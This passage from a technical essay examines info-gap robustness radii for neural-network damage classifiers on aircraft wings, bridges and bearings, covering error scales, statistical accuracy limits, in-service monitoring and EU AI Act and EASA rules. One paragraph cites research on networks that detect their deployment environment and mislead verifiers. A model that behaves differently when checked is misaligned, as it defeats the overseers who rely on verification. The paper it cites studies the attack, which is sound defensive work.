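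Neither info-gap guarantee has failed, because a change of 0.6 is outside both radii. But an engineer who expected the alarm with the larger radius to perform better in a frost would have picked the wrong one.

Better information about the frost would have changed the ranking. If the engineers knew that cold always moves the two features by equal amounts in opposite directions, they could include only such changes in their sets. The two-feature alarm's score would then fall by only $h$ at horizon $h$, because the rise in the second feature offsets half the loss from the first. Its robustness would be 1, and the one-feature alarm's would still be 0.5. Hayes and colleagues found that ecologists who use info-gap typically ignore dependence between uncertain quantities, and a box around a feature vector does not account for it either.

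They also found that users tend to ignore uncertainty about the structure of their models. The equivalent for a classifier is a missing class. The wing networks could identify only nine panels, and no amount of error around recordings of those nine would show what the networks do when a tenth panel comes off.

Sniedovich's *Third and Final Call for The Reassessment of the Use and Promotion* (2013) quotes another request by Hayes and colleagues that users argue why the method should give insight in their case. The argument above is good for sensor error, but it has an awkward consequence. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, recommend robust satisficing mainly for decisions where probabilities are unknown or only roughly known. Their example is a seventeen-year-old choosing a college, who can't attach a meaningful probability to getting on with a roommate.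 They doubt that anyone will ever predict satisfaction with a college as well as meteorologists predict the weather.

Engineers can often estimate the probabilities of sensor noise. For example, they can record the same bridge fifty times in an afternoon and measure how much the features vary. The radius is therefore most reliable for errors whose probabilities engineers can often estimate, and least reliable for changes whose probabilities they can't. It is still useful when a manufacturer guarantees a maximum error without giving a distribution, or when even a rare mistake would be unacceptable.

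### The scale of the errors

Suppose classifier A gives the wrong class only when feature 1 reads more than 0.3 too low, and classifier B gives the wrong class only when feature 2 reads more than 0.2 too low. If each feature can be off by up to $h$, A's robustness is 0.3 and B's is 0.2, so A ranks first.

Now suppose that errors in feature 1 tend to be twice as large as errors in feature 2. The analyst lets feature 1 be off by up to $2h$ and feature 2 by up to $h$. A's robustness drops to 0.15 and B's is still 0.2, so B ranks first, although neither classifier has changed. In general, if feature $i$ can be off by up to $s_i h$, the robustness values are

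$$\hat h_A = \frac{0.3}{s_1},\qquad \hat h_B = \frac{0.2}{s_2}$$

and A ranks first only as long as $s_1/s_2$ is below 1.5. Hayes and colleagues list "arbitrary error model parameterisation" among their four main concerns about the theory in practice.

Ben-Haim allows for such scales in his lecture notes, where each option's set grows in proportion to an estimated error $\sigma_i$, but the theory doesn't supply the estimates. His explanation of the two-urn paradox that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 shows how much can depend on them. In Ben-Haim's version, one urn holds 49 white and 51 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. Most people prefer to draw from the known urn whether the winning color is black or white. No single estimate of the unknown mix makes the known urn the better bet in both cases.

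Ben-Haim explains this by letting the set of possible probabilities grow $\eta$ times as fast for the unknown urn as for the known one. Suppose white wins and the player estimates that the unknown urn is 50% white. With $\eta=1$, the unknown urn is more robust at every required chance of winning below 50%. With $\eta=2$, the known urn is more robust at every required chance up to about 48%. Treating the unknown urn as more uncertain is reasonable, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.01, with which the known urn would be more robust only up to about 16%.

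The objection is strongest for classifiers that combine different kinds of input, such as a frequency, a temperature and a strain. Pixels in an image, or readings from one accelerometer, at least share a unit. Multiplying every scale by the same number changes all the robustness values in the same proportion and does not change their ranking.

A common way to make features comparable is to divide each one by its standard deviation across the dataset, as Levene and Harris did with their noise. But a feature can vary widely across recordings because it responds strongly to damage, which is what makes it useful. If sensor noise is the same in both features and feature 1 varies twice as much only because it responds more to damage, dividing by the standard deviation ranks B above A even though A tolerates more noise. Repeated recordings of one unchanged structure give a better scale for sensor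 noise, though they don't measure slow drift.

An engineer may not need exact scales. Knowing that errors in feature 1 are no larger than errors in feature 2 is enough to put A first, because the ranking changes only when the ratio of feature 1 errors to feature 2 errors reaches 1.5. Analysts could report this ratio alongside the two robustness values. With nine features there are eight independent ratios, and a ranking that holds for all reasonable values of them will be harder to find.

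### Does more robustness mean a better chance of success?

People who use info-gap theory usually hope that the more robust option is also more likely to work. Schwartz and colleagues describe the student's aim as finding a college that is "likely to be satisfactory" even if the estimates are wrong, which sounds like a claim about probability. Mogensen (2022) challenges robust satisficing on this ground in a related method from the RAND research institute. The rule may seem plausible only because people tacitly assume the probabilities that severe uncertainty is supposed to rule out.

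Ben-Haim accepts that a more robust decision can have a lower probability of success. In his 2011 paper he looks for conditions under which ranking decisions by robustness gives the same order as ranking them by probability of success, so that robustness is a "proxy" for probability. His three theorems all require monotonicity, meaning that the outcome moves in only one direction as the uncertain quantity rises. The most general theorem also requires coherence, a condition on how the info-gap sets relate to the true probability distribution. He also cites work by Lior Davidovitch showing that any such theorem needs very strict conditions.

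Monotonicity is easiest to explain with a single uncertain number. Suppose only the first feature's sensor is in doubt, and the alarm threshold is 3.4. With the second feature at its nominal value of 1, the two-feature alarm sounds when the first feature reads at least 1.2, and the one-feature alarm sounds when it reads at least 1.4. The nominal reading is 1.5, so the alarms' robustness values are 0.3 and 0.1, respectively. Whenever the one-feature alarm sounds, so does the two-feature alarm. The more robust alarm is therefore at least as likely to detect the damage, whatever the probabilities of the sensor's errors.

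Ben-Haim's 2020 lecture notes go further and state that, for a single uncertain number, robustness is a proxy for probability with any loss function. The two networks with a nominal reading of 5 are a counterexample. Network A is more robust, but unlike network B, it stops recognising the damage when the reading rises above 6. If all readings from 0 to 100 are equally likely, A succeeds 2% of the time and B 95.5% of the time. Neural network scores often rise and then fall as an input increases, so engineers can't assume monotonicity.

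Another of Ben-Haim's results covers options with separate uncertainties, like classifiers A and B. Let $v_i$ be the value of option $i$, with estimate $\tilde v_i$ and error scale $\sigma_i$, and let $v_c$ be the lowest acceptable value. The robustness is

$$\hat h_i = \frac{\tilde v_i - v_c}{\sigma_i}$$

Suppose that $\tilde v_i$ is the true average of $v_i$, that $\sigma_i$ is its true standard deviation, and that the standardized error $(v_i-\tilde v_i)/\sigma_i$ has the same distribution $G$ for every option. The probability of success is then

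$$P_i = 1 - G(-\hat h_i)$$

so the option with the higher robustness is at least as likely to succeed. The user doesn't have to know what $G$ is, only that all the options share it.

The table applies this result to the two classifiers. It gives each robustness in standard deviations of the relevant feature's error, followed by the probability of a wrong answer.

| Errors in the features | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | A is wrong | B is wrong |
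|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.1 in both | 3 | 2 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.2 in feature 1 and 0.1 in feature 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Feature 1 always off by exactly 0.2, up or down; feature 2 normal, 0.1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0% | 2.3% |
| Normal, 0.2 and 0.1, but feature 2 reads 0.15 too low on average | 1.5 | 2 | 6.7% | 30.9% |

With normal errors and no bias, the conditions hold and the classifier with the higher robustness is wrong less often. When feature 1's errors are twice as large, A would still rank first on the unscaled values of 0.3 and 0.2, but it is then wrong about three times as often as B. So if an analyst ignores the scales, the classifier with the higher robustness may be the one that is wrong more often.

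Correct scales aren't enough either. If feature 1 is always off by exactly 0.2, its errors have the same standard deviation as before but a differently shaped distribution, and A never fails even though its robustness is lower. If feature 2 has a constant bias, the estimate is no longer the true average, and B fails nearly a third of the time despite its higher robustness. A drifting sensor could cause such a bias without changing the computed radius.

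The conditions are harder to meet for a full network, because its score depends on many features. Two networks that receive the same noisy inputs can have scores with differently shaped distributions, because each network transforms the inputs differently. An engineer who can simulate the noise well enough to check that the shapes match can also count each network's mistakes directly.

Ben-Haim offers some indirect evidence that robust choices are often good bets in practice. In his lecture notes, he cites a preliminary survey of 34 foraging studies, which suggests that many animals settle for enough food and guard against surprises instead of maximizing their expected intake. He argues that competition would have removed animals that bet badly. That argument doesn't apply to a set of 100 trained networks, because they have faced no selection in the field.

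## What can a robustness radius show about a deployed system?

A proven robustness radius shows only that one frozen network classifies one recording correctly under every error in the stated set.

Worden and colleagues contrast this kind of bound with the confidence bounds of probabilistic methods, which are "not guarantees, only probabilities". But they also say that a safety-critical application needs a figure for the likelihood of misclassification. A likelihood is a probability, and the proof doesn't contain one. To say how often the network will be right in service, an engineer needs to know more:

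- The errors in service stay inside the set, or leave it only at a known rate.
- Apart from those errors, new cases resemble the test cases.
- The labels are right. This was easy on the wing, because the engineers knew which panel they had removed. On a bridge, an inspector may have missed a crack, and a large radius around a mislabelled recording then shows only that the network repeats the inspector's mistake.
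- The sensors, the feature calculations and the software match the ones that the engineer analysed.

Even small differences in software can matter, because rounding depends on the order of operations. In standard double precision, $(10^{16}+1)-10^{16}$ gives 0, but $(10^{16}-10^{16})+1$ gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such differences in the deployment environment and use them to mislead verifiers. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. An ordinary damage classifier is unlikely to behave like this by accident, so the attack matters most to someone buying a network from an untrusted supplier.

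Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can themselves create security risks. An engineer who reports a radius should therefore also report the conditions under which it holds.

### The wing network in numbers

At $h=0.01$, network 74 from the aircraft-wing experiment had the highest worst-case accuracy of the 100 networks, 84.85% (504 of the 594 test recordings).

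Let $\pi$ be the share of all future recordings that the network would classify correctly under every error of up to $h$. If $k$ of $N$ independent test recordings pass, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit on $\pi$ that holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

$$\pi \ \ge\ \frac kN-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2N}}$$

With $\alpha=0.05$ the margin is 5.0 percentage points, so the limit is 79.8%. (Hoeffding's inequality is simple but loose. An exact binomial calculation gives about 82%.)

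This limit assumes that the engineer chose the network before looking at the test recordings. Worden and colleagues appear to have picked network 74 using those recordings, and the best score among 100 networks is partly due to luck. To allow for this, the engineer can set each network's limit to have a $0.05/100$ probability of being wrong, which keeps the chance that any of the 100 limits is wrong below 5%. The margin then grows to 8.0 points and the limit falls to 76.8%. Choosing the network on separate validation recordings would avoid the extra 3 points of margin.

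Finally, suppose 5% of the errors in service exceed 0.01. At worst, all of them fall on recordings that would otherwise have passed, so the engineer has to subtract another 5 percentage points.

| Claim about network 74 at $h=0.01$ | Accuracy of at least |
|---|---|
| On the 594 test recordings | 84.8% |
| On new recordings, for a network chosen in advance | 79.8% |
| On new recordings, for the best of 100 networks | 76.8% |
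| The same, if 5% of errors exceed 0.01 | 71.8% |

If large errors were equally common on all kinds of recording, the last figure would be 95% of 76.8%, or 73.0%. The true accuracy could be much higher than these lower limits, because real errors rarely take the most harmful form for every recording.

The margins still make a big difference to what an engineer can promise. A network would need a worst-case accuracy of about 93% on the test recordings to support a claim of 80% accuracy in service under the same assumptions. None of the 100 networks reaches that at any non-zero horizon in the slides, where the best is 92.26%, at $h=0.002$.

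### Repeated recordings of the same damage

The calculation also treats the 594 recordings as independent. Engineers can take off a panel once and record the wing's vibration dozens of times before putting the panel back. Those recordings share the same temperature, sensor mountings and tightness in the remaining screws, so they provide much less information than recordings of separate removals.

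The slides don't include the number of separate removals. Suppose there were three for each panel, or 27 in all, with equal numbers of test recordings from each. The engineer can treat the share of each removal's recordings that pass as one observation. With $N=27$, the margin for the best of 100 networks is 37.5 points instead of 8.0, and the service limit drops from 71.8% to 42.3%. With a single removal per panel, the limit would be 14.9%, barely more than the 11.1% that a classifier gets by always predicting the same panel.

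Even the 14.9% is unjustified if the engineers split the data at random, as in many bearing studies, and put recordings of the same removal in both the training and test sets. The data also come from only one wing, so a limit for other wings cannot be calculated from them.

The bearing experiment has the same weakness, despite having far more recordings. Harvey and colleagues tested their candidates on 13,824 recordings, and candidate B kept 85.5% worst-case accuracy at $h=0.014$. If the recordings were independent, the Hoeffding margin would be only 1 point, before any allowance for choosing among candidates. But they came from three bearings, each assembled eight times. Counting each of the 24 assemblies as one observation raises the margin to 25 points. And since each condition had only one bearing, B's accuracy may partly reflect differences between the individual bearings rather than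 between the faults.

### How far can service conditions move a feature?

*Deep Generative Models in Condition and Structural Health Monitoring* (2025) describes how aircraft structures go from sub-zero temperatures at cruising altitude to intense sun and repeated heating and cooling on the ground. The 700 recordings of the intact wing could supply the missing scale for the novelty features, at least for ordinary variation between recordings. But converting the horizon of 0.01 into a range of temperatures would require recordings of the same wing, in the same condition, at several temperatures.

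Basic mechanics gives some idea of the sensitivity. For a simple vibrating structure with stiffness $k$ and mass $m$, the natural frequency is

$$f=\frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac km}$$

If warm weather lowers the stiffness by 1%, the frequency falls by about 0.5%. Adding 1% to the mass, for example with fuel, has about the same effect. For a resonance at 1,500 Hz, in the middle of the band Worden and colleagues used, 0.5% is 7.5 Hz. Their spectra had lines about 1 Hz apart, so the peak would move by seven or eight lines. A feature that uses fixed lines would then measure a different part of the peak, and the change in its value would depend on how steep the peak is there.

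The comparison is more direct for the bearing, because Harvey and colleagues measured $h$ in standard deviations of the signal. If the accelerometer's sensitivity drifts by 1%, a reading three standard deviations from zero moves by 0.03 standard deviations, about twice the horizon of 0.014. For a signal with peaks of that height, the set covers a sensitivity drift of less than 0.5%.

A drift outside the set doesn't necessarily cause mistakes. One of candidate B's two features starts by centring and rescaling the signal, which cancels a change of sensitivity. The info-gap analysis at $h=0.014$ neither covers the 1% drift nor shows that it would cause mistakes. An engineer who expects this kind of drift can multiply the test signals by 1.01 and count the mistakes.

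### Setting $h$ from recordings

Repeated recordings of one unchanged structure can set $h$ as well as the scales, if the engineer spreads them over many days. Let $\tilde x$ be the features under the conditions of the original test, $x^{(j)}$ the features on day $j$, and $s_i$ the scale of errors in feature $i$. The horizon needed to cover day $j$ is

$$D_j=\max_i \frac{|x^{(j)}_i-\tilde x_i|}{s_i}$$

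Suppose the engineer sets $h$ to the largest of $n$ such values. If more than 5% of all days needed a larger horizon, the chance that $n$ independent days included none of them would be less than $0.95^n$, which is below 5% for $n=59$. So 59 independent days are enough for 95% confidence that at most 5% of future days will need a horizon larger than $h$. Lowering that share to 1% with the same confidence takes 299 days.

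The days must be a fair sample of the service conditions. Fifty-nine consecutive summer days are not independent and include no frost, and fifty-nine recordings from one afternoon are worse. The 95% confidence also applies only to the errors. If the engineer combines it with the 95% limit for network 74, the confidence that both hold is only 90%.

A harder problem is that most of these recordings will come from an undamaged structure, so the engineer has to assume that a cold day moves the features of a cracked bridge about as far as those of an intact one. This assumption may be wrong, because a crack can open or close as the temperature changes. It is worth checking, even with only a few recordings of known damage.

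The horizon that covers every measured error may not give the strongest claim. Apart from the sampling margins, the guaranteed accuracy in service is

$$A(h)-\varepsilon(h)$$

where $A(h)$ is the worst-case accuracy and $\varepsilon(h)$ is the share of errors larger than $h$. A larger $h$ lowers both. Suppose that 5% of errors exceed 0.01, 2% exceed 0.014 and none exceeds 0.02. Network 74's worst-case accuracies at those horizons are 84.85%, 81.31% and 74.58%, so the differences are 79.85%, 79.31% and 74.58%. The engineer can promise over 5 points more by accepting that one error in 20 will fall outside the set. To avoid another selection effect, the engineer should choose $h$ on different recordings from those used to calculate the final limit.

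This approach requires an estimate of a probability, $\varepsilon(h)$, which info-gap theory was meant to do without. But the engineer only has to estimate the share of errors beyond one horizon, not their full distribution or how they depend on each other inside the set. If the engineer can't estimate even that share, the radius still ranks networks under the chosen set of errors, but it gives no figure for their accuracy in service.

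### Monitoring in service

Nobody knows the error in a particular reading from a running system, but an engineer can still check whether an error of up to $h$ could have changed the network's answer. If the error was no larger than $h$, the error-free reading lies in the box of size $h$ around the new reading. If the network gives the same class everywhere in that box, the error can't have changed the class. This check takes one interval pass and doesn't need the true class.

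Readings that fail the check can go to an inspector. On the 594 unmodified test recordings, network 74 would flag at most 90 at $h=0.01$. In service it could flag more, because a reading already off by 0.01 has a box that reaches up to 0.02 from the error-free reading. The worst-case accuracy at 0.02 corresponds to 443 recordings classified correctly, so up to 151 could fail the check. The check doesn't catch a wrong answer that stays the same throughout the box.

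Some flags are unavoidable for any useful classifier. Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that if a network must keep its answer within a fixed distance of every allowed input, and the allowed inputs form one connected region, then it must give every allowed input the same answer. The proof links any two inputs by a chain in which each input is within that distance of the next. The answer can't change from one input to the next, so it is the same at both ends. Damage that grows gradually could produce such a chain, since the features would pass through every stage between "undamaged" and "cracked". An engineer can therefore promise a radius of $h$ for most readings but not all.

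The engineer also has to check whether $h$ is still large enough. After each inspection that finds no damage, they can take a new recording of the structure and recalculate $D_j$. If $D_j$ is expected to exceed $h$ in 5% of checks, it should do so about 3 times in 60. At that rate, it would exceed $h$ eight or more times in only about 1% of sets of 60 checks, so that many would be a good reason to stop relying on the old $h$. A plot of $D_j$ over time may show a slow drift sooner.

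Inputs unlike anything in the training data need a separate check. *Techniques for Reliable, Safe and Robust AI Applications*, by König, Copado and colleagues, reviews methods that detect such inputs using the softmax confidence or the distance from the training data in feature space. A distance check would catch the faulty sensor that reported 50 for the bridge alarm's first feature, but a confidence check might miss it because the score was far above the threshold. König and colleagues also describe networks with an explicit "unknown" class, which could help when a tenth wing panel comes off.

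All of these checks are valid only while the network's weights stay fixed. If the operator retrains the network, the engineer has to compute the radii again.

### What standards and regulators require

The most relevant technical standard is ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). It covers formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about what a network can do, and defines stability as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change. One of the questions it gives for stability is "what is the largest stable domain?", which is very close to the question people use info-gap analysis to answer.

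The standard also warns that a guarantee around one test sample doesn't extend to other samples. A user has to describe the domain, the set of possible inputs, using clearly defined attributes such as signal amplitude, and should set limits on those attributes. An info-gap model has no largest uncertainty set, so an engineer following the standard would have to choose a horizon of uncertainty for the deployment claim, even though the theory doesn't require one. The standard allows comparisons between networks only when they perform the same task and the user applies the same criterion on the same domain. Its clause on stability doesn't set a minimum radius.

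In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act contains the main legal requirement on robustness, but it doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems with uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered through the product laws in Annex I, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were delayed. Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which might include a bridge monitor, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

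Under the amended Act, whether a damage classifier is high-risk depends mainly on whether its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A classifier used to decide when to close a bridge would probably have this safety function, while one used only to make maintenance cheaper might not.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its environment. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require the same for robustness and doesn't name a robustness metric. It also lets providers achieve robustness through redundancy, such as a backup system. An operator could therefore improve a system's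 robustness in the legal sense by adding a second set of sensors, without changing the network's radius. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and aims to inform the standards and measurement methods meant to supply the missing detail.

Separate rules apply to machines and aircraft. The European Commission must write requirements for AI safety components in machinery. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements and apply by 2 August 2028. Future aviation rules on such components must take the Act's requirements into account, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting the details.

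EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, building on its earlier concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA also took comments on a new issue of the concept paper until 12 August 2026. EASA's approach requires engineers to define an operational design domain, the range of operating conditions in which the model is supposed to work. For a wing monitor, that range would have to include temperatures and loads, which a radius of 0.01 in novelty units doesn't describe.
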